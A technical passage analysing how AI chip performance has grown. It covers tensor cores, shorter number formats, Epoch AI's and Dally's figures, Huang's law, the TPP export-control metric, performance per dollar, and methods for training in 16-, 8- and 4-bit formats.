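Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. On the AI chips in the study, memory capacity and bandwidth (the data it can deliver per second) both doubled about every four years. At these rates, FP32 speed grows 20-fold in ten years, while memory capacity and bandwidth grow less than sixfold. Connections between chips also improved more slowly. The standard link, PCI Express, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, doubling every six years. NVIDIA's own link, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes per second on the H100.

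Tensor cores widen the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed, but shorter numbers do not. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to deliver about 0.84 trillion FP32 numbers per second. To keep its ordinary FP32 units busy, the chip has to do about 80 operations for each number it reads. TF32 numbers take up as much memory, but the tensor cores process them seven times faster, so the requirement rises to about 590 operations. It stays at about 590 for FP16 and INT8 on the tensor cores, because halving the length of the numbers doubles both the speed of the arithmetic and how many numbers memory delivers per second.

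Peak speed can also understate progress if memory and connections improve faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's research overview *AI chips* includes a November 2026 index that accounts for all three. By this measure, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Why the averages differ

The average gain for tensor-FP16 is 8 times in the 2023 study but "roughly 10x" in its summary, apparently a looser rounding based on the same evidence. Epoch AI later repeated the comparison with chips released up to October 2025 and found average gains of 6 times for TF32, 11 times for tensor-FP16 and 13 times for INT8.

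The database had grown considerably by then. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the database now includes some chips that their makers clearly intended for machine learning but that have no record of training a notable model. Many entries are blank because datasheets don't give every speed for every chip.

The update also uses a different method. For each format, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of peak speed against release date, then measures the average gap between that line and the FP32 line over the years both cover. A chip can therefore affect one line without affecting the other. In the data, Google's TPU v5p has a tensor-FP16 speed but no FP32 speed, while Intel's Data Center GPU Max 1550 has an FP32 speed but no tensor-FP16 speed. The 2023 method could not have used either chip, because it calculated the ratio between a chip's two speeds.

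The choice of average matters too, because the gains vary widely between chips. The update's data include both FP32 and tensor-FP16 speeds for 47 chips (not the same 47 as in the 2023 study), and the gains from FP32 to tensor-FP16 range from 2 to about 120 times. The table shows some examples, with speeds in teraFLOP/s.

| Chip | FP32 | Tensor-FP16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40 (2022) | 91 | 180 | 2 times |
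| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (2022) | 83 | 330 | 4 times |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 160 | 1,300 | 8 times |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 | 15 times |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 80 | 2,500 | 31 times |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 62 | 2,200 | 35 times |
| Intel Gaudi3 (2024) | 14 | 1,700 | about 120 times |

The median gain of the 47 chips is about 8 times. The ordinary mean is about 15, because a few very large ratios pull it up. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the gains, is about 10. It is the closest of the three to the update's method, which also averages logarithms. The published figures of 8, 10 and 11 are therefore compatible. All three give extra weight to designs that come in many versions, such as the V100, which accounts for ten of the 47 entries, each with a gain of about 8.

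Comparing trend lines can understate the speed gain from INT8. On the A100 and H100, INT8 is twice as fast as tensor-FP16, so if tensor-FP16 is 11 times as fast as FP32, INT8 should be about 22 times as fast. The update's figure is only 13. This is probably because the INT8 line includes many small, slow chips for running trained models, such as Huawei's Ascend 310, which does 16 trillion operations per second. It also includes Google's TPU v4, which is no faster in INT8 than in BF16.

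An average gap is also informative only if the trend lines are nearly parallel. Epoch AI says this appears to have held so far, but warns that flagship chips may follow different trends from the rest. Among NVIDIA's flagships, the gap widened from 8 times to 31 between the V100 and Blackwell Ultra, because tensor-FP16 speed rose 20-fold and FP32 speed only 5-fold. For a current NVIDIA flagship, about 30 is a much better estimate than the average of 11.

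### Tensor-core speeds in the FP16 trend

In the Epoch AI article *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that 16-bit floating-point (FP16) speed had grown by 36% a year. He attributed this to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialised designs, and described tensor cores as an additional improvement. The trend therefore presumably includes only the FP16 speeds of ordinary arithmetic units, which is also how Epoch AI's documentation defines the FP16 column.

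Epoch AI's data list the same speed for ordinary FP16 and tensor-FP16 on eight chips: NVIDIA's B200 and Blackwell Ultra, AMD's MI250X, MI300A and MI300X, Amazon's Trainium1 and Inferentia2, and Meta's MTIA v1. Three more AMD chips, the MI300, MI308X and MI325X, have no separate tensor-FP16 entry. Their FP16 speeds are almost certainly tensor-core figures too, because they are about eight times the chips' FP32 speeds, as on the MI300X. On the H100, ordinary FP16 is only twice as fast as FP32.

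All eleven chips date from late 2021 or later, while the series begins in 2016, so their high speeds make the trend steeper. The table shows how much the growth rate changes when the same kind of straight-line fit excludes them.

| FP16 entries in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 84 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Without the 8 that match the tensor-FP16 speed | 27% | 2.9 years |
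| Without all 11 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| All 84, with the 11 set to twice the chip's FP32 speed | 23% | 3.4 years |

The first row reproduces Rahman's result. The last row includes the newest chips, but with their ratio of FP16 to FP32 speed set to the H100's. It differs little from the row above, so the slower growth isn't just a result of dropping recent hardware.

The corrected rates also agree with what Epoch AI said when it introduced the database in 2024. It estimated that raw operations per second were growing by around 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. Part of the 36% therefore comes from those further gains, which Rahman treats as separate.

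### The share of overall progress

Epoch AI says that tensor cores and shorter formats account for about half of the improvement in performance since their introduction. This makes sense if "half" means half of the doublings in speed. The tensor-FP16 data run from May 2017 to October 2025, or 8.4 years. Over that time, FP32 speed would double 3.7 times at its long-run rate. The elevenfold gain from tensor-FP16 adds another 3.5 doublings, or 49% of the 7.1 total. The same calculation gives 52% for TF32 and 45% for INT8.

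This share depends on when it is measured, because FP32 speed can keep growing after the one-time move from FP32 to tensor-FP16. If the gain from that move stayed at 11 times and FP32 speed kept growing at its long-run rate, the share would fall to 31% by 2035.

Tensor-FP16's share of the progress also depends on how fast the underlying hardware improves. If FP32 speed had grown by only 20% a year since 2017, it would have doubled 2.2 times, and tensor-FP16 would account for 61% of the progress. In Epoch's data, NVIDIA's data-centre flagships come close to this case. Their FP32 speed rose from 11 teraFLOP/s on the P100 in 2016 to 80 on Blackwell Ultra in 2025, or about 24% a year. FP32 speed rose faster on NVIDIA's gaming cards, from 11 teraFLOP/s on the GTX 1080 Ti in 2017 to 83 on the RTX 4090 in 2022, or about 44% a year. This is probably because FP32 matters more for graphics than for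 AI.

A newer figure leads to a similar range. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in machine-learning performance per chip at roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015. The overview doesn't define performance, but a suitable measure in Epoch's database is the highest speed in any format of 8 bits or more. Over ten years, growth of 1.6 times a year compounds to a factor of 110. If FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, it would account for a factor of 20, leaving a factor of about 5 for tensor cores and shorter formats. If FP32 speed grew by 20% a year, it would account for a factor of 6, leaving 18.

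### The H100's 59-fold gain

Epoch AI cites the H100 as a chip with an unusually large gain, saying it is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32. But the table beneath that statement lists 2,000 trillion operations per second for INT8 and 67 trillion for FP32, the same 30-fold gain as in the 2023 study.

The higher number, a 59-fold gain, almost certainly compares a sparse INT8 peak with a dense FP32 one. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion INT8 operations per second for the H100, which is 59 times the FP32 figure of 67 trillion. The INT8 figure has an asterisk and the FP32 figure does not. In another edition of the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) explains that the asterisk marks speeds with sparsity, and that speeds without sparsity are half as high.

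The mistake adds the equivalent of 2.3 years of FP32 progress, raising the H100's advantage from 11.3 years to 13.5 after rounding. It doesn't seem to affect the averages, because the table lists dense peak speeds for the A100's and H100's tensor cores.

### Design choices behind the ratios

A chip's gain from a shorter format depends partly on its FP32 speed. AMD's MI300X is faster than the H100 in both FP32 and tensor-FP16, but its tensor-FP16 speed is only 8 times its FP32 speed, compared with 15 times for the H100, because its FP32 speed is so much higher. Gaudi3's gain of about 120 times mostly reflects very slow FP32 arithmetic. In the 2023 study, the L40 was the fastest chip in FP32, while the H100 was the fastest in TF32, tensor-FP16 and INT8.

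Designers can also reduce a format's speed. In Epoch AI's data, INT8 speed falls from 5,000 trillion operations per second on the GB200, a version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, to 160 trillion on Blackwell Ultra, while FP32 speed falls only from 90 to 80 teraFLOP/s. INT8 therefore goes from about 55 times as fast as FP32 to twice as fast.

NVIDIA's own specifications show a similar fall, so this is probably not a typing error. The table compares the speeds of boards with eight GPUs each, in quadrillions of operations per second.

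| Format | Eight B200 GPUs | Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TF32 | 18 | 18 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 36 | 36 |
| FP8 | 72 | 72 |
| INT8 | 72 | 3 |
| FP4, dense | 72 | 108 |
| FP4, sparse | 144 | 144 |

Except in the dense FP4 row, the tensor-core speeds appear to be peak speeds for sparse calculations. For INT8, 72 quadrillion operations per second across eight B200s is 9 quadrillion each, twice the speed in Epoch's data.

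In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA cut INT8 speed by 96%, left FP8 speed unchanged and raised dense FP4 speed by half. INT8 slowed because NVIDIA provided little hardware for it, although 8-bit integers still need only small multipliers and a quarter of the storage of FP32. The chip can still do 8-bit arithmetic roughly 60 times faster than FP32, but only in FP8.

Because the INT8 trend has 68 entries, Blackwell Ultra's low INT8 speed makes the average gain only about 5% lower than it would be if the chip's INT8 were as fast as its FP8. If more new chips had slow INT8 but fast FP8, the average would fall further, even though 8-bit arithmetic was as fast as ever. Epoch AI's documentation lists columns for INT8 and INT4 but none for FP8 or FP4, so a comparison using these columns would not show that the fast 8-bit format had changed from INT8 to FP8.

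Software affects which formats chipmakers support. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which researchers try a shorter format and get a modest benefit on existing chips, and chipmakers then add dedicated circuits that make the benefit much larger. A format's gain can therefore rise over several chip generations even if the format doesn't change.

Epoch avoids this problem when it compares whole chips. In its work on performance per dollar, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures computing power in dense 8-bit operations, in either FP8 or INT8. By that measure, NVIDIA's boards with B200 and Blackwell Ultra GPUs are equally fast.

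## How far AI chips outran Moore's law

Moore's law is about transistor counts, but comparisons with AI chips usually assume that speed should also double every two years, or grow 32-fold in ten years. NVIDIA's advertised peak speeds rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2022, which put them about 32-fold ahead of that pace. Adjusting for how many bits each number uses cuts this lead to about fourfold. Over the past decade, the adjusted lead is only about twofold per watt, and smaller per dollar.

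### Dally's breakdown

The thousandfold figure comes from Dally's 2023 slides, which compare the speeds of NVIDIA chips at running trained models.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Type of peak |
|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | FP32 |
| M40 | 6.84 | FP32 |
| P100 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100 | 125 | FP16 in tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 261 | INT8 in tensor cores |
| A100 | 1,248 | INT8, sparse |
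| H100 | 4,000 | INT8 or FP8, sparse |

The chart's axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS" (trillions of INT8 operations per second), but the first four speeds are for floating-point formats. The last two speeds on the chart are sparse peaks, and using dense peaks instead would halve the total gain to about 500-fold.

In May 2026, Dally extended the comparison to 12 years in a lecture at the National University of Singapore. According to a transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he put the gain at 5,000 times. This fits the 20 petaFLOP/s that Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory*, gives for one Blackwell GPU. Sun (2025) lists the same number as a sparse FP4 peak, with a dense peak of 10. (The B200 boards in the previous section are slightly slower, at 18 petaFLOP/s per GPU with sparsity.)

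| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Complex instructions are mainly the matrix instructions that run on tensor cores. Dally gave no figure for them in the lecture, so the factor of 13 comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors. Blackwell joins two dies, each a single piece of silicon, in one package that NVIDIA sells as one GPU. Dally conceded that counting them as one GPU was cheating a little.

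The last step, from the H100 to Blackwell, increased speed fivefold. Shrinking each number from 8 bits to 4 doubled the speed and adding a second die doubled it again, so all other changes made the chip only about 25% faster.

Dally's factor for number formats comes from the energy of a multiplication, which falls to about a quarter each time the number of bits is halved. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore gives a factor of 16, although peak speed usually only doubles with each halving. For the step from 8 bits to 4, Dally spoke of almost another factor of four, but his total of 32 implies a factor of only two.

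The factor for the manufacturing process also measures energy. Dally found that moving from the 28-nanometre process to the 4-nanometre process only tripled performance per watt, although the names suggest a sevenfold improvement. He said the spacing of the chips' wires had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three.

Moore's law contributed more than a factor of three, because transistor counts rose by much more than that. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* gives 7.1 billion transistors for a chip of the K20X's generation, while Blackwell has 208 billion. That is 29 times as many, but well short of the 64 times that Moore's law implies for 12 years. The additional transistors made room for more arithmetic units, which need more power. The older chip ran at 235 watts and the H100 runs at 700. None of Dally's factors covers this threefold increase in power, though several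 measure energy savings.

The chips' published speeds give another breakdown of the first thousandfold gain. The H100's FP32 speed, 67 teraFLOP/s, is 17 times the K20X's. The H100 runs dense INT8 operations 30 times as fast as FP32, and sparsity doubles that. Multiplying 17 by 30 by 2 gives about 1,000. FP32 is the only format compared across the two chips, and its speed grew by only about half as much as the Moore's law yardstick.

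### Huang's law

The idea that GPUs improve faster than Moore's law is called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newsletter The Chip Letter traces the idea to a 2018 speech in which Huang said that in five years GPUs had become 25 times faster at simulating molecules. A journalist at IEEE Spectrum coined the name, and a 2020 column by Christopher Mims in the Wall Street Journal popularized it.

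Huang's law has no fixed definition. Huang's original figure implies a doubling every 13 months. Mims wrote that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", which is barely faster than Moore's law. But his column cited a much faster gain, Dally's figure of 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, which is more than a doubling every year. That figure uses the A100's sparse peak. With the dense peak, the gain is 158-fold, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

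Huang's account of Moore's law has also changed. In 2018 he said it meant a tenfold gain every five years, although doubling every two years gives only 5.7. In a 2026 lecture at Stanford, he compared a millionfold gain at NVIDIA over ten years with a tenfold gain from Moore's law, according to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*. The million can't refer to a single chip, given Dally's figure of 5,000 over 12 years. It presumably includes better software and the use of many more chips at once. Dally says the computing power needed to train leading models grew 10-million-fold, with a factor of 5,000 coming from individual GPUs and 2,000 from running thousands of them in parallel.

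An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found Huang's law "strongly overstated". Speed had doubled every 2.3 years, or every 2.0 years for GPUs that researchers used in machine learning. But the study measured speed in FP32, which leaves out the gains from shorter formats and tensor cores. Its result is compatible with Dally's because FP32 speed rose 17-fold from the K20X to the H100, which is a doubling about every 2.4 years.

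In 2020, the technology writer Joel Hruska objected that Huang's law depended on Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that chipmakers were using up the easy improvements. He proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the law still held. The Chip Letter replies that Moore's law accounts for only part of the gain and that the trend has now lasted 11 years. It accepts the third objection, though, and proposes a weaker law, under which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an NVIDIA blog post by Merritt, reports that Dally expects the original law to continue.

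Advertised peaks have so far kept doubling about once a year. NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, has a sparse 4-bit peak of 50 petaFLOP/s, almost 13,000 times the FP32 speed of the K20X from nearly 14 years earlier. Progress within a fixed format is much slower. Rubin's dense 16-bit peak is 4 petaFLOP/s, 32 times that of the V100 from nine years earlier, which is a doubling every 1.8 years. Part of that gain comes from Rubin's second die. Each die is only 16 times as fast as a V100, compared with the 23 times that Moore's law would give.

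### Adjusting for the length of numbers

Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for using shorter numbers. The A100 peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s in FP16, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its INT8 and 4-bit peaks give the same score. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its TPP is the highest score.

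The measure comes from US export controls. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on this scale and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 was just over the limit. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, the department dropped the data-speed condition and gave the measure its current name.

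Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits lets one limit cover every format. A limit on operations per second alone would have been four times as easy to reach in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so regulators would have needed a separate limit for each format. The 2023 rules count only dense peaks. They also limit performance density (TPP divided by die area), because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips that each fell below the main limit.

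By this measure, the K20X scores 126 in FP32 and the H100 scores about 16,000, a 127-fold gain in ten years. That is four times the gain Moore's law would give over the same period. Blackwell scores 40,000, or 317 times the K20X's score, while 12 years of Moore's law would give a 64-fold gain. Per die, Blackwell's gain is about 160-fold.

TPP counts a 4-bit multiplication as a quarter of a 16-bit one, even when a network works equally well with 4-bit numbers and both multiplications are equally useful to its user. TPP is therefore better suited to comparing how much arithmetic hardware chips provide than how quickly they finish a task.

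Laws on AI models usually count operations whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Training a particular model on particular data takes about the same number of operations in any format, so using shorter numbers doesn't change whether it crosses the threshold, though it makes the threshold quicker and cheaper to reach. At peak speed, 100,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would need 4.6 days to do 10^26 operations in FP16 but about 19 hours in NVFP4. If the law weighted operations by their length, as TPP does, the NVFP4 run would count for a quarter as much as the FP16 run.

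### Performance per dollar

Chips have also become much more expensive. In a 2026 study of 24 types of AI chip, Epoch AI divided the combined TPP of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. On average, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

The Moore's law rate of 41% a year falls within that interval, so the study gives no clear evidence that performance per dollar beat it. From the first quarter to the last, the average rose by a factor of 2.5, from 0.56 trillion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 2.6. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

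The growth rate depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic. In the last quarter, more than half the spending went to the GB300, a version of Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI appears to have rated this chip by its dense peak in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, which gives a TPP of 60,000, but its TPP in FP16 or FP8 is 40,000. Repeating the fit on Epoch's quarterly figures with the lower score reduces the estimated growth from 49% to about 41% a year, the same as Moore's law.

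Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, while doubling every two years would give a factor of about 26 over the same period. The 200-fold gain fits the slower of two P100 versions, which NVIDIA (2016) rates at 18.7 teraFLOP/s in FP16, for a TPP of 299. Here too, the lead over Moore's law depends on NVFP4. In FP16, the GB300 is only about 134 times as fast as that P100, or 24 times as fast per dollar, which is slightly behind Moore's law.

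Prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.5 times as much as the GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. Export controls also affect value for money. At the end of 2024, the H20, which NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US limits, provided about a third as much TPP per dollar as the H100.

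In Epoch AI's older study, which covers a longer period but only FP32, speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 17-fold in ten years, about half as much as at the Moore's law rate.

### From the P100 to Rubin

Part of the gain from the P100 to Rubin came from larger chips and higher power. The P100 had one die and no tensor cores. Rubin has two dies, which NVIDIA describes as reticle-limited, meaning as large as chip-printing machines allow. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 square millimetres. The Rubin speeds are preliminary figures from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet.

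| | P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 336 billion | 22 |
| Total die area | 610 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Power | 300 W | 1,800 W | 6 |
| FP32 | 10.6 teraFLOP/s | 130 teraFLOP/s | 12 |
| FP16, dense | 21.2 teraFLOP/s | 4,000 teraFLOP/s | 189 |
| Highest TPP | 339 | 140,000 | 413 |
| Highest advertised peak | 21.2 teraFLOP/s | 50,000 teraFLOP/s | about 2,400 |

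Over ten years, the transistor count grew 22-fold, including the second die, compared with the 32-fold growth Moore's law would have given. Transistors per square millimetre rose only about eightfold.

Dividing the gains in speed by the growth in dies, transistors and power gives the following factors.

| Measure of speed | Per GPU | Per die | Per transistor | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
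| FP16, dense | 189 | 94 | 9 | 31 |
| Highest TPP | 413 | 206 | 19 | 69 |
| Highest advertised peak | about 2,400 | about 1,200 | 107 | 393 |

The gain in TPP per GPU is 13 times the Moore's law factor of 32. The gain per die is six times that factor, and the gain per watt is about twice that factor. In FP16, the gain per watt is almost exactly 32-fold. Moore's law doesn't cover power, so it is only a rough benchmark for gains per watt, but power matters because it limits how many chips a data centre can run.

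The real gain per watt may be smaller. The 1,800-watt figure is NVIDIA's assumption for one Rubin system, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the final figure at 2,300 watts. At that power and the datasheet's speeds, the gains per watt fall to 25-fold in FP16 and 54-fold in TPP.

Rubin does less FP32 arithmetic per transistor than the P100 because NVIDIA has used most of the added transistors for other things, including tensor cores and support for short number formats. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, while earlier chips were only twice as fast. NVIDIA also lists 400 teraFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication, which software reaches by emulating FP32 on the tensor cores. This is 38 times the P100's FP32 speed and six times its FP32 speed per watt.

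Speed per GPU also depends on whether one GPU means a package or a single die. NVIDIA has used both counts. Supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that its rack of 72 Rubin packages, each with two dies, has been called both NVL144 and NVL72. Adding dies to a package can raise speed per GPU even if each die stays the same, but it is becoming harder. HWCooling reports that NVIDIA cancelled a four-die version of Rubin because of technical problems.

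Most of the gain per watt in FP16 came early. The V100 appeared a year after the P100 and used the same 300 watts, but its tensor cores made it six times as fast in FP16. In the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, FP16 speed per watt rose about fivefold and TPP per watt about twelvefold, both less than the factor of 23 that Moore's law gives for that period.

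## Training models in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A shorter format speeds up training only if the network still learns in it. Training is more sensitive to rounding than running a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights hundreds of thousands of times, usually by tiny amounts, and a short format can round those changes away.

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes a batch of examples and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The backward pass then calculates a gradient for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the software multiplies the gradients by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the results, called updates, from the weights.

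### Numbers that vanish in FP16

The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. A gradient of 0.00000002 becomes 0, and the weight doesn't change. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) found that about 5% of the weight gradients in a Mandarin speech-recognition network were smaller than 2^−24. Multiplying these gradients by the learning rate makes them even smaller.

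An update that FP16 can store may still have no effect when the software adds it to a much larger weight. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.00098 apart. If a weight is 1 and the update is 0.0003, the sum, 1.0003, rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 1.3, but in FP16 it stays at 1. This can happen once the weight is about 2,048 times as large as the update.

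### Mixed-precision training

Narang and colleagues, who worked at Baidu and NVIDIA, avoided both problems by multiplying in FP16 and updating the weights in FP32. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a rounded FP16 copy for the multiplications.
2. In the forward pass, the tensor cores multiply FP16 numbers and add the products in FP32.
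3. The software multiplies the loss by a scale factor, such as 1,024. This makes every gradient in the backward pass 1,024 times as large.
4. It converts the weight gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024.
5. It multiplies them by the learning rate and subtracts the updates from the FP32 master weights.

With this scale factor, the gradient of 0.00000002 becomes 0.0000205, which FP16 can store with an error of about 0.1%.

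Some networks needed these safeguards far more than others. The Mandarin network lost 80% of its accuracy when the researchers updated FP16 weights directly. Multibox SSD, which finds objects in images, failed to train without loss scaling. With a scale factor of just 8, it scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Six image classifiers needed no loss scaling, and all scored within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 versions.

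Storing two copies of the weights takes 50% more memory than storing them once in FP32. Total memory use still fell by roughly half, because most of the memory in training holds activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

A larger scale factor keeps more small gradients from rounding to zero, but any gradient that exceeds 65,504 after scaling overflows. In a demonstration from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer rounded to zero without scaling, and more than a third still did with a factor of 65,536. Software therefore usually adjusts the factor during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the factor starts at a value such as 32,768. If any gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. After enough steps without an overflow,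 it raises the factor again.

BF16 made loss scaling mostly unnecessary because it has the same exponent range as FP32. Its smallest ordinary number is about 10^−38, far below any gradient that matters. But BF16's lower precision makes it worse than FP16 at adding small updates to large weights, so FP32 master weights remain standard. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, short fine-tuning runs (which adapt a trained model to a new task) often work without master weights if the learning rate is high.

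The peak speed of the V100's tensor cores is eight times that of its FP32 units. Narang and colleagues measured gains of two to six times on individual operations that were limited by arithmetic or memory speed, and smaller gains on others. They left the speed of complete training runs to later work. BF16 and FP16 have the same peak speed on most chips, so BF16's main advantage is that training is easier to keep stable.

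### FP8 and DeepSeek-V3

FP8 has too little range for gradients, weights and activations to share one scale factor, so early FP8 methods often gave each tensor its own. These methods used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range, in the backward pass. If a tensor's largest value maps to E4M3's maximum of 448, any value more than about 460,000 times smaller rounds to zero, and values well above that threshold already lose precision.

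The Chinese company DeepSeek applied scale factors to smaller groups of numbers when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Each group of 128 activations has its own scale factor, as does each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an unusually large number affects only its own group. This allowed DeepSeek to use the more precise E4M3 format in both the forward and backward passes, which *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) describes as a first.

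DeepSeek also had to work around the limited precision of the tensor cores in NVIDIA's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), which keep only about 14 bits when they add FP8 products. Its software moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products and added them there.

Some parts of DeepSeek-V3 stayed in wider formats. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers; the output layer; normalisation; and attention, which relates tokens to each other. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters, here 37 billion, are active for each token. The gating, which chooses which parts of the network process each token, also stayed in a wider format.

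The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the difference in loss between FP8 and BF16 training as less than 0.25%. That comparison used models smaller than DeepSeek-V3, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which also describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first open large model trained in FP8. *To FP8 and Back Again* is more cautious, arguing that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to write custom software if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money, and that new methods need testing beyond familiar models and settings.

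FP8 doubles peak speed over BF16 on the H100. In real training, Raghu Ganti of IBM Research puts the gain at up to 50%.

### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that, even with block scaling, training diverged when every linear (fully connected) layer used FP4. NVIDIA solved this by combining four techniques.

- **Wider layers.** About 15% of the linear layers stay in BF16, mostly those near the end of the network. Attention calculations, embeddings and normalisation also stay in 16 or 32 bits, and the master weights stay in FP32.
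- **Stochastic rounding.** A gradient of 0.1 lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. NVIDIA uses it only for gradients, because it makes individual errors larger.
- **Hadamard transforms.** These spread an unusually large number over its neighbours by adding and subtracting the values in a group. For example, a four-number transform turns 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, which halves the largest value. Transforming both matrices leaves their exact product unchanged. NVIDIA transforms 16 numbers at a time, and only when it calculates weight gradients.
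- **Square blocks.** The backward pass reads the weight matrix by columns instead of rows. If the blocks ran along rows in one pass and columns in the other, the same weight could round to two different values. NVIDIA gives each 16 × 16 block of weights one scale, so both passes use the same rounded weights.

NVIDIA tested this method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of text, and trained an FP8 version for comparison. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% compared with 59.5%, but NVIDIA suspects that part of this difference is noise.

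Making up a small difference in loss can take much more training. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats. Its loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 in NVFP4 and 2.5% higher in MXFP4. The MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 version's loss. If making up one percentage point of loss takes a third more training, a 4-bit run has to be considerably faster per token than a BF16 run to save any time at equal quality. Switching to BF16 near the end of training can close much of the gap.

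The gap seems to shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a difference of less than 0.6% from BF16 for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters, which is smaller than the difference for one with 3 billion. NVIDIA then trained two much larger models in NVFP4, Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that NVIDIA knows of.

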